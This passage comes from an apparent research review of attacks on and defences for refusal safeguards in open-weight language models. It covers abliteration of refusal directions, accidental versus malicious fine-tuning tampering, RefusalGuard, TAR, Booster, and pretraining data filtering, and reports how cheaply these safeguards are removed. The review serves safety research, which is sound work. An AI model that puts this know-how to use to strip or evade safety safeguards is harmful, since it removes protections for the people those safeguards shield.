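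The second argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who downloads an altered model doesn't care how it was altered. The third is the strongest, but it concerns the overall risk of open weights more than the risk this method adds. Arditi and colleagues are probably right about the added risk. They also expected the overall risk to grow as models become more capable, and the existence of a second cheap way to undo refusal doesn't make the first less worrying.

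*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older models with newer ones, some from 2026, and found that removing refusal had become harder in some cases but not in general.

### Accidental erosion and deliberate removal

Refusal can also weaken unintentionally. A company might fine-tune a model on its own harmless documents, after which the model answers requests it used to decline. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this accidental tampering, and uses malicious tampering for deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards. The difference matters for judging a defence, because someone who wants the model to keep refusing will cooperate with the defence.

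RefusalGuard is a defence for people who are willing to use it when they fine-tune a model. Asif and Amiri first studied how fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the refusal cone, the region of directions that control refusal. As training went on, the cone moved, and activations on harmful requests had a smaller component along the original cone. A larger share of each training update also fell along refusal directions. The rate of harmful answers rose along with these changes.

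Their method tries to prevent the damage by leaving the original weights frozen and training small edits to the activations. It adds a penalty for the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace, the space spanned by the cone's directions. With δ for the edit and P for the projection onto that subspace, training minimises

loss = task loss + λ·‖Pδ‖²

averaged over the edited tokens and summed over the edited layers. Suppose that refusal depends on the first of two coordinates. An edit of (3, 4) then costs 9λ, while an edit of (0, 5), which is equally long, costs nothing. The model can still learn, but it is cheaper to learn in directions that leave refusal alone.

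The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are earlier defences that also work on activations. The ranges cover three safety tests.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Answers with the top harm rating (%) | Accuracy on grade-school maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
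| LoRA, no defence | 69.0–75.0 | 65.5–69.0 | 76.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 21.5–27.0 | 32.5–36.0 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 10.5–14.5 | 26.5–29.0 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0 | 21.0–33.0 | 67.0 |

RefusalGuard almost completely preserves refusal by the first measure, and results were similar for the other four models. The second measure is hard to reconcile with the first, because if at most 2% of the answers were harmful, a grader should not have given 21% to 33% of them the top harm rating. RefusalGuard is much better than no defence by the second measure, but only about as good as RepBend, and it is worse than RepBend on one of the three tests (33.0% against 26.5%).

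The model also scores 9 points lower in maths with RefusalGuard. Asif and Amiri attribute this to the limits that RefusalGuard places on learning, but ten harmful examples teach no maths, so the gap looks more like lost ability than blocked learning. They call the trade-off favourable, and it may be for a company that mainly fears losing refusal.

None of this would stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards, because the penalty is part of the training procedure and whoever runs the training can set λ to 0. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about all defences that act during or after fine-tuning. These defences suit a developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, but nobody can enforce them on weights that other people hold.

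Even a defence built in before release may protect safeguards only from accidental damage, not from deliberate tampering. Hossain and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35, and a version trained with a defence called CRL averaged 0.26. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85.

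### Training that resists tampering

Developers of open-weight models therefore need safeguards built into the weights that survive tampering. Many researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily undo their safety. In one common approach, they simulate an attack during training and reward the model for staying safe.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most damaging version of each, and counted it only if the model lost at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. A model that complies with everything but has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Five of the 21 had been trained with published defences, including one that simulates the removal of the refusal direction. The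 best of the five, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR-trained model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

Some defences withstand a weak attack. With at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. Against the full-strength attack, harm scores were at least 0.82 for both defences they compared, with or without tuning. Such a defence might protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it would not stop a model's owner from removing the safeguards on purpose.

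Casper and colleagues note that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, while the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* puts the figure lower, at dozens of examples and a few minutes. Inventors usually test a defence against the attack it was designed for, which probably explains much of the gap between their results and those of others.

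### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A different approach is to keep a model from learning how to do dangerous things, so that it can't explain them even if it doesn't refuse.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They searched the training data for a list of technical terms. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. The other sent some of these documents to a classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, as measured by harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

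The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the filtered-out subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the Circuit Breaker defence. Filtering therefore protects against accidental recovery of the knowledge and, to some extent, against deliberate attack.

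Running 10,000 steps costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection, writing that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and that the main obstacle may be the data. The research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. It is still unknown how good the data must be for an attack to succeed.

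Maiwald and colleagues tested the method on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and their training data left out proteins from viruses. Larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins and took more computing to restore, but restoring even the largest cost at most about $80. The missing data is easier to find in this case because the researchers had removed it from a public database.

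Removing individual tokens from training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model could match the performance of their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

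Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data filtered to remove medical content learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. A developer can therefore combine data filtering with refusal training.

One clear limit of filtering training data is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding Circuit Breaker prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. They argue that a person who can find the passage may not need the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because experts search better than novices and models may too, but they know of no direct test.

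The second limit is that filtering suits knowledge but not general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specific scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a willingness to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any data. Removing toxic text has made some models easier to jailbreak. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal for harms that require no expertise, such as harassment. Filtering is also difficult in subjects such as computer security, where attack and defence use the same knowledge, because a filter would remove it for both.

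### What developers can do with the same directions

Knowing how to remove refusal easily also helps developers, who can do so before publishing a model's weights and measure what the model is then able and willing to do. The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering and full-access audits, which include such tests, the two most important measures for open-weight models. But Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

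A developer can also use a refusal direction to reduce over-refusal. Ablating it for every request would remove too many justified refusals, so the developer needs something like Aziz and colleagues' classifier, which decides for each request whether to ablate it.

Developers can also use these directions to keep a model's behavior stable. RefusalGuard protects refusal directions while a model learns something new, and activation capping keeps a model near its assistant character during a conversation. A developer who hosts a model can apply capping or a classifier for every user, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can choose not to use either.
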